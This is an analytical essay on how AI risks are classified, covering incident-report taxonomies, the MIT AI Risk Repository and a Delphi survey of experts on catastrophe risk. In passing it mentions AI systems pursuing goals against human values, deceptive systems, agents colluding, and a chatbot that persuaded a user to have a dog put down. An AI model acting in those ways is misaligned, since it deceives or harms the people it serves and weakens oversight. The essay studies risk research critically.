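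Deliberate harm is much harder to classify. Mengesha and colleagues could not reach a result for AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms or for deepfake investment scams. Attackers do not report their attempts, and victims who fend off an attack may not either, so nobody knows the exposure. The same lack of data makes OWASP's defense effect hard to test.

### What the law adds to the record

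Reporting laws could fill some of these gaps by requiring companies to disclose incidents that never reach the news, but Mengesha and colleagues describe the existing laws as narrow and fragmented.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Who receives it | Must the reports be public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | No |
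| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | EU AI Office | No |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier AI developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | California's Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of frontier AI developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | State authorities | No |

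SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Article 55 has applied since August 2025. The EU had planned to apply its main rules for high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Golpayegani and colleagues report that amendments from this proposal entered into force in July 2026. Article 73 concerns high-risk systems, so its reports will probably start to arrive later than the EU first planned.

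Even then, the reports may add little to public databases. Reports under the two EU articles go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement to combine or publish them. The American laws would probably not cover most of the harm in the chatbot case, because a dangerous conversation with one user is far below catastrophic scale. Article 72 of the AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, but does not specify how to analyze the data.

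New reporting duties will also make official counts harder to interpret at first. When a duty takes effect, a larger share of incidents gets reported, so the count will rise even if AI systems have become no more dangerous. Officials will have to wait for a second year under the same rules to make a fair comparison, and they will still need figures on how much the systems are used. The American crash rule requires companies to report crashes but apparently not total miles, so Mengesha and colleagues had to piece together the mileage from an industry association's estimates and Waymo's social media posts.

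## Classifications built from incident reports

Incident counts are poor evidence of how common a harm is, but incident reports might still show which categories a risk list needs. However, most researchers who classify incidents sort them into a scheme that experts have already written. The incidents may lead them to add categories, or may only provide examples of the existing ones.

### The circularity problem

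Suppose experts divide AI failures into technical faults and deliberate misuse, and a researcher sorts 100 incidents into the two categories. The researcher learns how common each kind of failure is among those incidents, but can't discover a third kind if every incident has to go into one of the two. Incident data sorted this way rarely changes how the categories are defined, and it would be circular to cite the sorted incidents as proof that the definitions are right.

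In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) list the mismatch between forward-looking risk categories and records of past incidents as an unsolved problem. They note that a taxonomy based on AI methods and written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents in "other". Adding categories would fix this, but continual revision makes years hard to compare, so maintainers have a reason to leave the categories unchanged.

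Researchers can test a set of expert categories by letting coders, the people who assign the labels, answer "none of these". If coders rarely choose that answer, the result supports the categories. If they choose it often, researchers can build new categories from the unmatched cases. The test is only meaningful if researchers report how many cases did not fit.

Researchers can also derive categories from incidents without starting from an existing scheme. For *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji and colleagues took 283 cases from AIAAIC, tagged each with a cause of failure, and merged and regrouped the tags into a taxonomy. But before tagging, they had removed cases in which the harm did not come from a failure of the technology, so criminal use of a system that worked as designed could not become a category.

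### Three studies and their starting schemes

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault, which they picked out by hand from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. For harms, they started with two earlier taxonomies and added privacy harms from a third. For causes, which they call failure modes, they started with Raji and colleagues' taxonomy and used the MIT repository's classification of causes to brainstorm more.

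*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) classifies the risks of AI agents at work, starting from Li and colleagues' scheme. Most of its material is hypothetical. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, wrote 8,356 risk scenarios from descriptions of 2,078 job tasks in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. The researchers added 222 workplace incidents from three public databases and 11 failure cases from a red-teaming study of agents.

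*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classifies what people did after an incident. It starts from MIT's AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy, which sorts 831 measures from 13 published frameworks into 23 subcategories. The researchers collected 9,705 news records from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, with 72% coming from the OECD monitor. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to extract the reported responses. The final set had 6,893 records, because the model found no response in 2,803 and a formatting fault lost another nine.

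| | Li and colleagues | La Malfa and colleagues | Popchanovska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Harms and causes | Risks of agents at work | Responses to incidents |
| Sample | 499 incidents | 8,356 generated scenarios, 222 incidents, 11 failure cases | 6,893 incident records |
| Who coded | Two researchers | A language model for the generated scenarios, researchers for the rest | A language model, checked against two people on 300 records |
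| Agreement between coders | No figure | No figure in the main text | Jaccard index 0.66, kappa 0.76 |
| Result | 41 harms in 12 categories, 14 failure modes in 4 | 44 subcategories in 15 categories | 32 subcategories in 8 categories |
| Share that fitted no existing category | No figure | No figure in the main text | No figure for the original scheme; 1% for the extended one |

### How magazine submissions became a category

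Two members of Li's team coded the incidents. They trained together on a random tenth, coded the rest separately, and met periodically to discuss every disagreement until they reached consensus. They could assign each incident up to two harms and any number of failure modes. If a report did not establish whether anyone was harmed, they assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong.

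One group of reports did not fit the harms on the starting list. Several magazines had closed their online submission pages because they received more poor AI-generated submissions than their editors could handle. The earlier taxonomies included damage to human creativity, but only as a gradual effect on society as AI takes over creative work. The editors had the more immediate problem of separating machine-written stories from human ones.

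Li and colleagues therefore defined a new harm, "Overburdening ecosystems", for AI-generated material that floods a space meant for human work. They worded it broadly enough to include job application portals as well as magazines. They also recorded that the harmed party in such a case is an organization that never chose to use the AI system.

This was the only new harm among the 41, although the researchers substantially altered some of the others. All 12 broader harm categories also came from the three earlier taxonomies. Coding the incidents may have removed more harms from the scheme than it added. Li and colleagues published only the 41 harms they had used in coding, but La Malfa and colleagues count 48 subcategories in the scheme. If both counts refer to the same codebook, seven harms on the experts' list had no incidents.

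The causes changed much more. Raji and colleagues had covered only engineering failures, so Li and colleagues added four failure modes for the way people use a system:

- malicious use (198 incidents)
- undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as passing off AI art as human work (80)
- improper use, such as a lawyer filing AI output without checking it (23)
- contested use, where it is unclear whether anyone used AI at all (7)

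They don't report how many incidents fitted none of the original failure modes, but their totals allow an estimate. At least one of the four new modes applied to 301 incidents. The original modes, failures of design, development and release, applied to 112, 118 and 9 incidents, or at most 239 altogether. If every incident received at least one failure mode, then between 260 and 301 of the 499 incidents (52% to 60%) involved only new modes.

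So more than half of the incidents probably had no place in the starting scheme for causes. This is strong evidence that incidents can change a taxonomy's boundaries, but weaker evidence that the earlier experts had overlooked something, because Raji and colleagues had deliberately excluded misuse.

Earlier incidents, as well as expert judgment, had shaped some of the categories in the starting schemes that Li and colleagues used to sort later incidents. The taxonomy that supplied the privacy harms came from a review of 321 incidents, and one of the two general harm taxonomies had been tested by its makers on 39 incident reports.

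Other researchers now use Li and colleagues' categories as a starting point. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), researchers gave experts 12 scenarios about an invented chatbot and asked which of the same 14 failure modes might explain each one. The MIT AI Risk Repository added Li and colleagues' taxonomy in December 2025, along with a MITRE taxonomy based on 135 chatbot incidents, according to its *Repository Update* (2025). Li and colleagues had drawn on the repository's classification of causes, so their taxonomy and the repository are not independent sources when they agree.

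### How much of the workplace taxonomy came from real events

La Malfa and colleagues matched each scenario to the closest category or subcategory in Li and colleagues' scheme, or marked the scenario "unmatched" if none fit. They then looked for recurring themes among the unmatched scenarios. Themes that fit within an existing category became new subcategories, and the rest became new categories.

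The 222 incidents made up 2.6% of the 8,589 cases. Including the 11 failure cases raises the share to 2.7%, but those 11 came from researchers testing agents. MITRE would call such evidence "demonstrated" rather than "realized".

At least one category, "Geopolitical and Security Risks", came only from this small share of incident-based scenarios, and none of the 8,356 generated scenarios belongs in it. This is probably because the model wrote about one job task at a time, and someone thinking about a nurse's or an accountant's duties is unlikely to think of a threat to national security. The researchers give the same explanation for why so few generated scenarios concern the functioning of society.

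For the other 14 categories, the main text does not separate what came from the incidents from what came from the model. Most of the extension probably came from the model, because it supplied 97% of the cases. "Operational Failures", with 744 generated scenarios, and "Strategic Failures", with 293, have no full equivalent in any of the ten established classifications that La Malfa and colleagues checked. It would be useful to know how many incidents, if any, these two categories contain.

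The category sizes are shares of generated scenarios, not of real events. The two largest categories are erroneous actions by agents (30.6%) and the erosion of workers' skills and oversight (21.3%). La Malfa and colleagues warn that these figures are not estimates of how often the risks occur. They asked 45 workers to rate scenarios from their own occupations, and the average plausibility rating was 4.03 out of 5. But the 450 ratings covered only 100 different scenarios, and a high plausibility rating does not show that an event has happened.

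Generated scenarios are therefore closer to expert elicitation than to incident data, with a language model in place of the experts. Like expert judgment, they have the advantage of being able to include slow harms. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a gradual loss of critical thinking is unlikely to appear in databases that define an incident as a single event. For example, news outlets may never report on an accountant who slowly stops checking an agent's work.

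### Responses that the mitigation scheme lacked

Popchanovska and colleagues derived categories more directly from the incidents. They had GPT-5 mini draft categories from batches of responses to 2,000 incidents, with instructions to rely only on the data. Then they compared each draft subcategory with MIT's mitigation scheme and grouped the ones that did not match into new categories. The model may still have learned expert categories in training, but it did not have to choose from a list of them.

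The result was nine new subcategories. Two went into existing categories, and the other seven formed four new categories: restrictions on a system after an incident, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and denial.

The clearest addition is denial, or refusing to accept responsibility. MIT's scheme had nothing like it because it covers only actions that make a risk less likely or less damaging, and denial does neither. Yet companies do respond this way, and the model applied the label 288 times. Popchanovska and colleagues included denial by classifying what people did after an incident instead of ways to reduce a risk. The same change explains the legal category, since the original scheme covered only an organization's own actions and so left out court action against it.

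Some of the other additions overlap with the old scheme. For instance, the new category for restrictions covers shutting a system down, but MIT's subcategory for incident response already mentioned emergency shutdowns. Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge that this is a finer division of an existing idea.

In the first version of their paper, from March 2026, the researchers reported a 67% increase in the coverage of the original subcategories, which they calculated by dividing the 9,629 labels in new subcategories by the 14,365 in old ones. That ratio depends on how often the model used the new labels, so it would rise if newspapers printed more stories about lawsuits. The number of subcategories grew by 39%, from 23 to 32. In the revised version, the researchers explain that the label shares do not measure an expansion of the taxonomy.

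Theirs is also the only one of the three studies with a published figure for how consistently people applied the categories. Two annotators labeled the same 300 records without seeing each other's answers, and the researchers compared them with the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = labels that both annotators chose ÷ labels that either annotator chose

If one annotator chooses "investigation" and "lawsuit" and the other chooses "investigation" and "compensation", they share one label out of three, and the index is 0.33. Across all 300 records, the index was 0.66, and the annotators chose identical sets of labels for 81 records. Kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76. The model agreed with each annotator somewhat more than the annotators agreed with each other.

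These are respectable results for records that can have up to five labels. But the annotators and the model saw only the names of the subcategories, not their definitions. The results show that people interpret the names in similar ways, but they don't show whether the written definitions would separate the subcategories in practice.

### Do the studies report unmatched cases well enough?

Papers that build classifications from incident reports mostly do not say how many incidents the existing scheme failed to fit. Li and colleagues describe the new harm but don't give the number of incidents that led to it. La Malfa and colleagues marked unmatched scenarios, which was good practice, but their main text does not say how many there were or how many were real incidents. Popchanovska and colleagues report that 67 of 6,893 records, or about 1%, received only the label "Other". They counted these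 after extending the scheme, so the figure shows that the new version fits the data it came from, but not how badly the old version fitted.

Popchanovska and colleagues report that 77% to 81% of the records in each database have at least one label from a new subcategory. The old scheme would have missed a smaller share, because most records have several labels and many of the others are old ones. The share of records with only new labels would be more useful, and someone could calculate it from the published dataset.

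A small number of unmatched cases can also be misleading. La Malfa and colleagues asked 26 workers to classify five scenarios each under three schemes, with "no good fit" as an option. The workers chose that option for three of the 130 classifications under the new scheme and for four or five under Li and colleagues' scheme and the MIT taxonomy. But under the MIT taxonomy, 52% of the classifications went into a single category for AI safety, failures and limitations. Almost anything that goes wrong with an AI system fits that description, so researchers should report the size of the largest category along with the number of unmatched cases.

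Coders also force cases into categories. In one of Popchanovska and colleagues' records, an engineer interrupted a company event to protest, and an executive answered, "I heard your protest, thank you." The model labeled this as denial, although the researchers concede that the reply was hardly a response to an AI incident. In another record, about a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a murderer, the model listed a restriction on the system, but the restriction in the article concerned an Apple news tool.

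A stronger test would keep the old scheme fixed, let two people mark incidents that fit none of its categories, and publish the number of such incidents before anyone adds a category. The researchers would then try the extended scheme on incidents not used to make it. La Malfa and colleagues came closest to this last step by drawing the scenarios for their 26 workers from a held-back pool. But that pool mixed real incidents with generated scenarios, and the published success rates do not separate the two.

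## How the MIT AI Risk Repository merges published taxonomies

Slattery and colleagues also started from existing schemes when they built the MIT AI Risk Repository, and changed them where cases did not fit. Their cases were risk descriptions copied from published documents, whereas the earlier cases were incidents. Each description is one entry in the database, so a risk that 40 documents mention has at least 40 entries. They described the method in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026.

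### From 17,288 records to 74 documents

In April 2024, the team searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and seven preprint servers. They looked for documents that mentioned AI, a word such as "harm" or "hazard", and a word such as "taxonomy" or "framework". They also checked which papers the documents cited and which papers cited them, and asked experts what the search had missed. They kept 43 documents out of 17,288 records.

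To qualify, a document had to propose its own classification of AI risks that arise in more than one industry and place. The team excluded documents that only discussed other people's lists, covered a single sector or a single category of risk, or were not in English. They added the rule against single-category documents after registering their research plan.

Two reviewers screened the titles and abstracts with ASReview, software that learns from reviewers' decisions and moves the most promising records to the front. They planned to stop once they had seen 50 irrelevant records in a row and met three other conditions, one of which was finding four key papers they already knew. Only three had appeared. The software had placed the fourth several thousand records further down, which the team blamed on a bug. When they switched to a different model, the missing paper appeared within the first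 two records. The check exposed this problem, but it could only detect missing papers that the reviewers already knew about.

Since then, experts and members of the public have recommended another 122 documents, and the team has accepted 31. It accepted 22 of the 44 recommended by March 2025, but only nine of the 78 recommended between then and December. The drop may mean that few unfamiliar frameworks were left, or that people were suggesting less suitable ones.

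Extractors copied the wording of each risk in the 74 documents as closely as they could and recorded the page it came from.

### How best-fit framework synthesis works

Health researchers described best-fit framework synthesis in 2011, in a review of people's views on drugs that might prevent cancer. The method is quicker than building categories from nothing. Slattery and colleagues applied it in these steps:

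1. Choose the published taxonomy that best suits the purpose.
2. Code a sample of entries against it.
3. Look for common themes among the entries that do not fit.
4. Add, reword, split or merge categories to make room for them.
5. Code more entries and repeat until the categories are stable.

The MIT AI Risk Repository team started its taxonomy of harms from *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, because it was among the most cited and most comprehensive taxonomies. The DeepMind taxonomy had six areas: discrimination, information hazards, misinformation, malicious uses, human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harm.

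| Round | Entries coded | Main changes | Subdomains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | A seventh area for failures of the AI system itself; new categories for security flaws, competition between developers and weak governance | 24 |
| 2 | 100 more | Names widened to cover more than language models; some categories merged | 22 |
| 3 | The remaining 577 | One category split into two | 23 |

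In the third round, the team split the category "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which had covered both how a system behaves and what it can do. A model that is good at breaking into computers is dangerous even if it has no goals of its own, because a criminal can use it. The team therefore moved such abilities into a new subdomain, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities".

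Entries that did not fit any category led to most of the first round's changes. The split came from the co-authors' feedback after one of them had coded everything, and the entries it affected already had a category. The boundary is still blurred because the older subdomain's definition also mentions systems that use dangerous capabilities such as deception. An entry about a deceptive AI system could reasonably go in either subdomain.

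Lethal autonomous weapons had their own category after the first round but not after the second, and the list of changes does not mention the removal. In the detailed descriptions, the team mostly attributes harm from these weapons to deliberate human decisions, which may be why it now falls under malicious use, along with cyberattacks and other weapons. The team acknowledges that such a weapon can also malfunction.

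The repository's starting point had a lasting influence, as six of its seven final domains correspond to Weidinger and colleagues' six areas. Slattery and colleagues accept that an existing framework creates a "lens", and say they tried to limit its effect by coding the exact wording of each source. This helps them decide where an entry goes, but does less to change which categories are available. They put all of *Harm to nonhuman animals from AI*, a 2023 paper by Coghlan and Parker, under "Environmental harm". That subdomain's definition mentions the energy used by data centers and the materials in AI hardware, but not animals. A company that used the subdomains as a checklist would probably overlook harm to farm animals or pets.

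The team reports how many entries it could assign to a domain, a figure that is mostly missing from studies that classify incidents. It coded 1,506 of the 1,725 entries (87%), compared with 91% of the 777 entries in the first version. If the earlier codes have not changed, about 16% of the entries added since then have no domain. The team says the final taxonomy could code "all relevant risks", so it presumably considered the other 219 entries too vague, or not really risks. Sorting them by the reason they were left out would show whether any of them describes a real danger that has no category.

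### A taxonomy of causes and a taxonomy of harms

The team built two taxonomies because the published lists used two kinds of category, and neither fitted neatly inside the other. Some lists classified risks by how they arise, for example through a designer's mistake, and others by their result, such as a privacy violation.

The Causal Taxonomy began as *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Yampolskiy, which combines four causes with two stages, before and after deployment. Three coders tried it and found "cause" too broad to apply. The final version instead asks three questions about each entry:

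- **Entity:** does the source blame a human, an AI system, or something else?
- **Intent:** was the outcome expected or unexpected?
- **Timing:** does the risk arise before or after deployment?

Each question also has an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases. The risk of someone using a language model to write fake news for political gain would be coded as human, intentional and after deployment. This is the most common combination, with 18% of entries.

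The answers reflect how authors describe a risk, which may differ from what causes it. Of the entries on unfair discrimination, 64% present it as an unintentional act by an AI system and only 8% as an unintentional act by people, even though people choose the training data and decide where to use the system. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from people and AI systems interacting, and that choosing between the two oversimplifies these risks.

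The Domain Taxonomy sorts entries by the kind of hazard or harm:

| Domain | Subdomains | Example of a subdomain | Share of documents | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Exposure to toxic content | 70% | 14% |
| Privacy and security | 2 | Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 67% | 13% |
| Misinformation | 2 | False or misleading information | 47% | 5% |
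| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 73% | 16% |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | Overreliance and unsafe use | 52% | 7% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 6 | Power centralization | 77% | 19% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | Lack of capability or robustness | 78% | 26% |

A risk can in principle belong to several domains, but coders assigned each entry only to the most relevant one. An entry about AI-generated disinformation might therefore count toward misuse rather than misinformation. This could partly explain why misinformation appears in the smallest share of documents.

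On the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* page, subdomain 4.2 is fraud and 4.3 is cyberattacks and weapons, but the *Patterns* paper swaps the two numbers. Citations should therefore give a subdomain's name as well as its number.

### Four versions and a 24th subdomain

| Version | Documents | Entries | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (August 2024) | 43 | 777 | 23 |
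| 2 (December 2024) | 56 | More than 1,000 | 23 |
| 3 (April 2025) | 65 | 1,612 | 24 |
| 4 (December 2025) | 74 | 1,725 | 24 |

The number of entries has grown unevenly. The nine documents added in version 3 contributed roughly 600 entries, or more than 60 each, while the first 43 documents averaged 18. The MIT AI Risk Repository team announced about 200 new entries in version 4, but the totals for versions 3 and 4 differ by only 113. The team may have removed some older entries or rounded up generously.

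How finely the extractors divided a document also matters. *AI risk categorization decoded*, one of the 13 documents added in version 2, has more than 300 categories, yet all 13 together added only about 300 entries. The extractors must have recorded at least some of that document at a coarser level.

In December 2024, the team called adding or removing categories a "stretch goal" for 2025. By April, they had added a subdomain for multi-agent risks. According to *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a summary of the update by the law firm Burges Salmon, the subdomain reflects recent research on complex interactions between AI agents.

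Much of its description comes from one document, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond and colleagues. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced that document, lists three ways groups of agents can fail. They can miscoordinate despite sharing a goal, come into conflict over different goals, or collude when people want them to compete. In one experiment, driving models that had learned either American or Indian customs for yielding to emergency vehicles blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios, although they all shared the goal of clearing a path. Inspecting each model alone might have revealed nothing wrong, which is a good argument for a separate category.

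The repository added a subdomain for multi-agent risks although few documents discussed them. Judging by the published coding, only three of the 65 documents in version 3 did, and version 4 added two more. Hammond and colleagues' document is coded to no other subdomain, so a strict reading of the rule against documents about a single category of risk would have excluded it. The team may have considered it broad enough because it discusses markets, security and military conflict.

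### What the average document covers

Documents cover eight of the 24 subdomains on average, ranging from one to 20. In the 2024 version the average was also about eight, or 34% of 23 subdomains. A company that used a typical published list as its checklist would therefore miss about two thirds of the subdomains. Slattery told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that decision-makers who rely on incomplete overviews could "develop collective blind spots".

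Although the overall average is stable, the documents added later cover slightly more subdomains. Based on counts for individual documents, the original batch averaged 7.8 subdomains and the 31 later additions averaged 9.3, excluding two documents with no codable risks. The broadest original document covered 16 subdomains, while a 2024 framework by Gipiškis and colleagues covers 20. Experts may be more likely to recommend wide-ranging documents, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that authors now think more broadly.

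Five subdomains appear in more than half of the documents, led by unfair discrimination (63%) and by cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (60%). The least common are multi-agent risks (7%) and AI welfare and rights (3%, or two documents). AI welfare probably has only three entries in the whole database, judging by how its percentages divide.

Some of these gaps also appear in law and policy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the wider project that includes the Repository, used a language model to rate government and other policy documents in AGORA, a collection from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory. Multi-agent risks and AI welfare were among the least covered subdomains in these documents too. Environmental harm and the centralization of power were also among the least covered, although about 40% of the published taxonomies mention each.

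### What a count of mentions measures

These percentages measure how much attention authors have paid to a risk. That attention may reflect real danger, but it also reflects fashion, funding and earlier papers. Most documents in the first version were narrative reviews that did not explain their methods in detail, so readers often cannot tell what evidence led an author to include a risk.

The ranking also depends on whether one counts entries or documents. Toxic content accounts for 8% of entries and cyberattacks and weapons for 5%. But only 33% of documents mention toxic content, compared with 60% for cyberattacks and weapons. Authors who write about toxic content may divide it more finely, with separate categories for hate speech, profanity and pornography.

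Counting documents still counts some work more than once. Weidinger and colleagues have three papers in the Repository, from 2021, 2022 and 2023. The first two appear to cover the same 13 subdomains, and the third covers those and two more. Slattery and colleagues describe the risks in these papers as "near-identical" but count the papers separately. As a result, one research team supplies three of the 12 documents that mention unequal performance across groups. The interim and final editions of the International AI Safety Report also count as two documents, although ten of the 11 subdomains in each are the same.

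Less direct copying is harder to measure. The repository excludes documents that only discuss other people's lists, which removes the most obvious cases, but a document that adapts an older list and adds two categories still qualifies. The 2021 Weidinger paper had 1,106 citations by November 2025, so many later authors had probably read it before they wrote their own lists. Researchers could test how much such borrowing matters by tracing which documents cite one another and counting each closely related group once.

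The results also change with the choice of documents. In the first version, the sources attributed 51% of the risks to AI systems and 34% to humans. By version 4, 16 months later, the figures were 42% and 38%. The actual causes of AI risk can hardly have changed that much in that time, so the difference must come mainly from adding different documents or coding them differently.

This makes one of the paper's recommendations risky. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address human-caused risks through training requirements and AI-caused risks through technical standards, and they give the share of entries for each. The distinction could help a regulator find relevant entries, but dividing a budget in those proportions would be a mistake. Slattery and colleagues are more careful about timing, noting that only 13% of entries concern risks before deployment but that the right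 balance depends on how frequent and severe those risks are, which they did not study.

Incidents enter the Repository only indirectly, through two incident-based taxonomies added in version 4, one by Li and colleagues and one by MITRE. Li and colleagues' taxonomy covers 15 subdomains, and MITRE's covers six of those. Neither added a subdomain, and neither has entries for AI systems pursuing their own goals or for dangerous capabilities. Those subdomains depend on other sources, which is unsurprising because such dangers may not yet have caused a reportable event. The Repository counts an entry based on dozens of incidents the same as one that an author imagined.

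### The authors' replies to the main objections

The Repository excludes non-English documents, which makes it less international than it could be. Slattery and colleagues say they lacked the resources to find and translate such work, though they included several documents by Chinese institutions that were available in English. For industries with their own dangers, they advise readers to use specialized lists as well. A general taxonomy may not cover every way a hospital's diagnostic tool can fail, for example.

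Copying and coding errors are another concern, because usually only one person handled each entry. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024), a single author has extracted and coded the material since version 2, and refers unclear cases to the rest of the team. Slattery and colleagues say they calibrated extensively and discussed difficult entries, but acknowledge that having two people do the work would reduce bias and error. Every entry gives its source and page number, so outsiders can check it.

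It is also unknown whether people outside the team would apply the categories in the same way. Slattery and colleagues have not tested this and recommend that somebody do so. A useful test would have several outsiders classify the same few hundred entries, and would report their agreement for each subdomain. Overall agreement could be fairly high even if coders constantly confused misaligned goals with dangerous capabilities, because those two subdomains together contain only 12% of the entries.

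For anyone setting priorities, the Repository's most serious limit is that it lacks information on how likely and how severe the risks are. Slattery and colleagues say they gave up some precision to be comprehensive, and that future work should assess likelihood and severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now directs people to the Repository to learn which risks exist, to its Incident Tracker for reported harms, and to an expert survey that rated the 24 subdomains to learn which risks matter most.

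## What 272 experts agreed on in a Delphi study

The expert survey of the 24 subdomains was a Delphi study, a more formal way of collecting judgments than any of OWASP's votes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries, in three anonymous rounds, how much harm each subdomain might cause by late 2030. The experts largely agreed about who is most exposed to AI risks and who should deal with them. They agreed much less about the chance of a catastrophe, the result that attracted the most attention.

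### Who took part and what they rated

Participants needed two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions on AI risk to qualify. The researchers invited 826 people by email or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other 109 or so presumably came through a public self-nomination form and professional networks. Of the 272 participants, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

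Each expert rated only the subdomains they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices but add no new protections against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

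The experts also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 industries are to each risk, and how responsible each actor is for addressing it. Finally, the whole panel saw all 24 risks and picked up to three that concerned them most.

### The risks with the highest ratings

The researchers numbered the levels of harm from 1 to 5 and averaged them. For example, one expert gave unfair discrimination a 70% chance of substantial harm and a 30% chance of severe harm, which works out at 3.3. These five risks had the highest averages:

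| Risk | Raters | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe under business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
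| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth, so the order of the top five means little. Mean severity also hides large differences, because the severity levels are far from evenly spaced. A risk that is certain to kill between 1 and 99 people scores 3, the same as a risk with even odds of doing almost nothing or killing more than a million.

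Under business as usual, the experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralization (11%). No risk fell below 5%.

Combining these figures would be a mistake. Eighteen independent risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but Saeri and colleagues expect catastrophes to be correlated and did not ask about the combined chance. One event can also count under several risks. For example, an AI system helping somebody make a biological weapon would fit both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

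The effect of mitigation is also hard to interpret because the researchers did not specify any measures, fearing that details such as a percentage of GDP would anchor the answers. One expert assumed controls on computing power and mandatory tests before release, while another, rating a different risk, assumed little more than content labels, takedowns and choice screens.

### What counts as a catastrophe

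The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm. The catastrophic level includes more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, several countries without power, a global collapse of democracy, and a total surveillance state. Any one of these appears to be enough, so the chance of catastrophe is higher than the chance of any single outcome. The experts' 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities therefore covers all the catastrophic outcomes, not just a million deaths.

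The financial threshold is probably the easiest to reach. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole were flourishing. The thresholds for deaths and money are equivalent only if a life is worth $100,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not match, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

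Some experts spread the $100 billion threshold over five years and wrote that scams or cyberattacks involving AI already cost more than $20 billion a year, which would make a catastrophe almost certain. The average estimate for weapons and cyberattacks was only 21%, so other experts must have interpreted the threshold differently or disagreed about current losses.

The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after pilot tests because some risks already caused more damage than that. This left a gap in the scale, since the level below ends at $10 billion. One participant asked what to choose for losses in between. An expert who expected a $50 billion loss had to call it either severe or catastrophic, and the choice would affect the headline figure.

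Forecasters in earlier tournaments estimated a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of catastrophe by 2030, but one tournament defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths. That definition probably explains much of the difference from the Delphi estimates, though the participants were also different.

### Where the experts agreed

Saeri and colleagues counted ratings of vulnerability or responsibility as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% matched it exactly. Their supplement gives the threshold for exact matches as 50%. The experts rated AI users and affected members of the public as the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies as the most responsible. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable industries.

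Agreement was strongest at the top of the scale. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the actor ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". This is partly because a median of 5 out of 5 requires at least half the experts to have chosen 5, whereas a median of 3 is possible even if few chose 3.

Some disagreements were about what the question meant. One expert rated governance bodies "minimally responsible" for fraud, arguing that judges are not responsible for the crimes they punish. The researchers defined responsibility as a combination of an actor's obligation to address a risk, its ability to do so and its part in causing the harm. A regulator could therefore have a strong obligation to address a risk even if it played little part in causing the harm.

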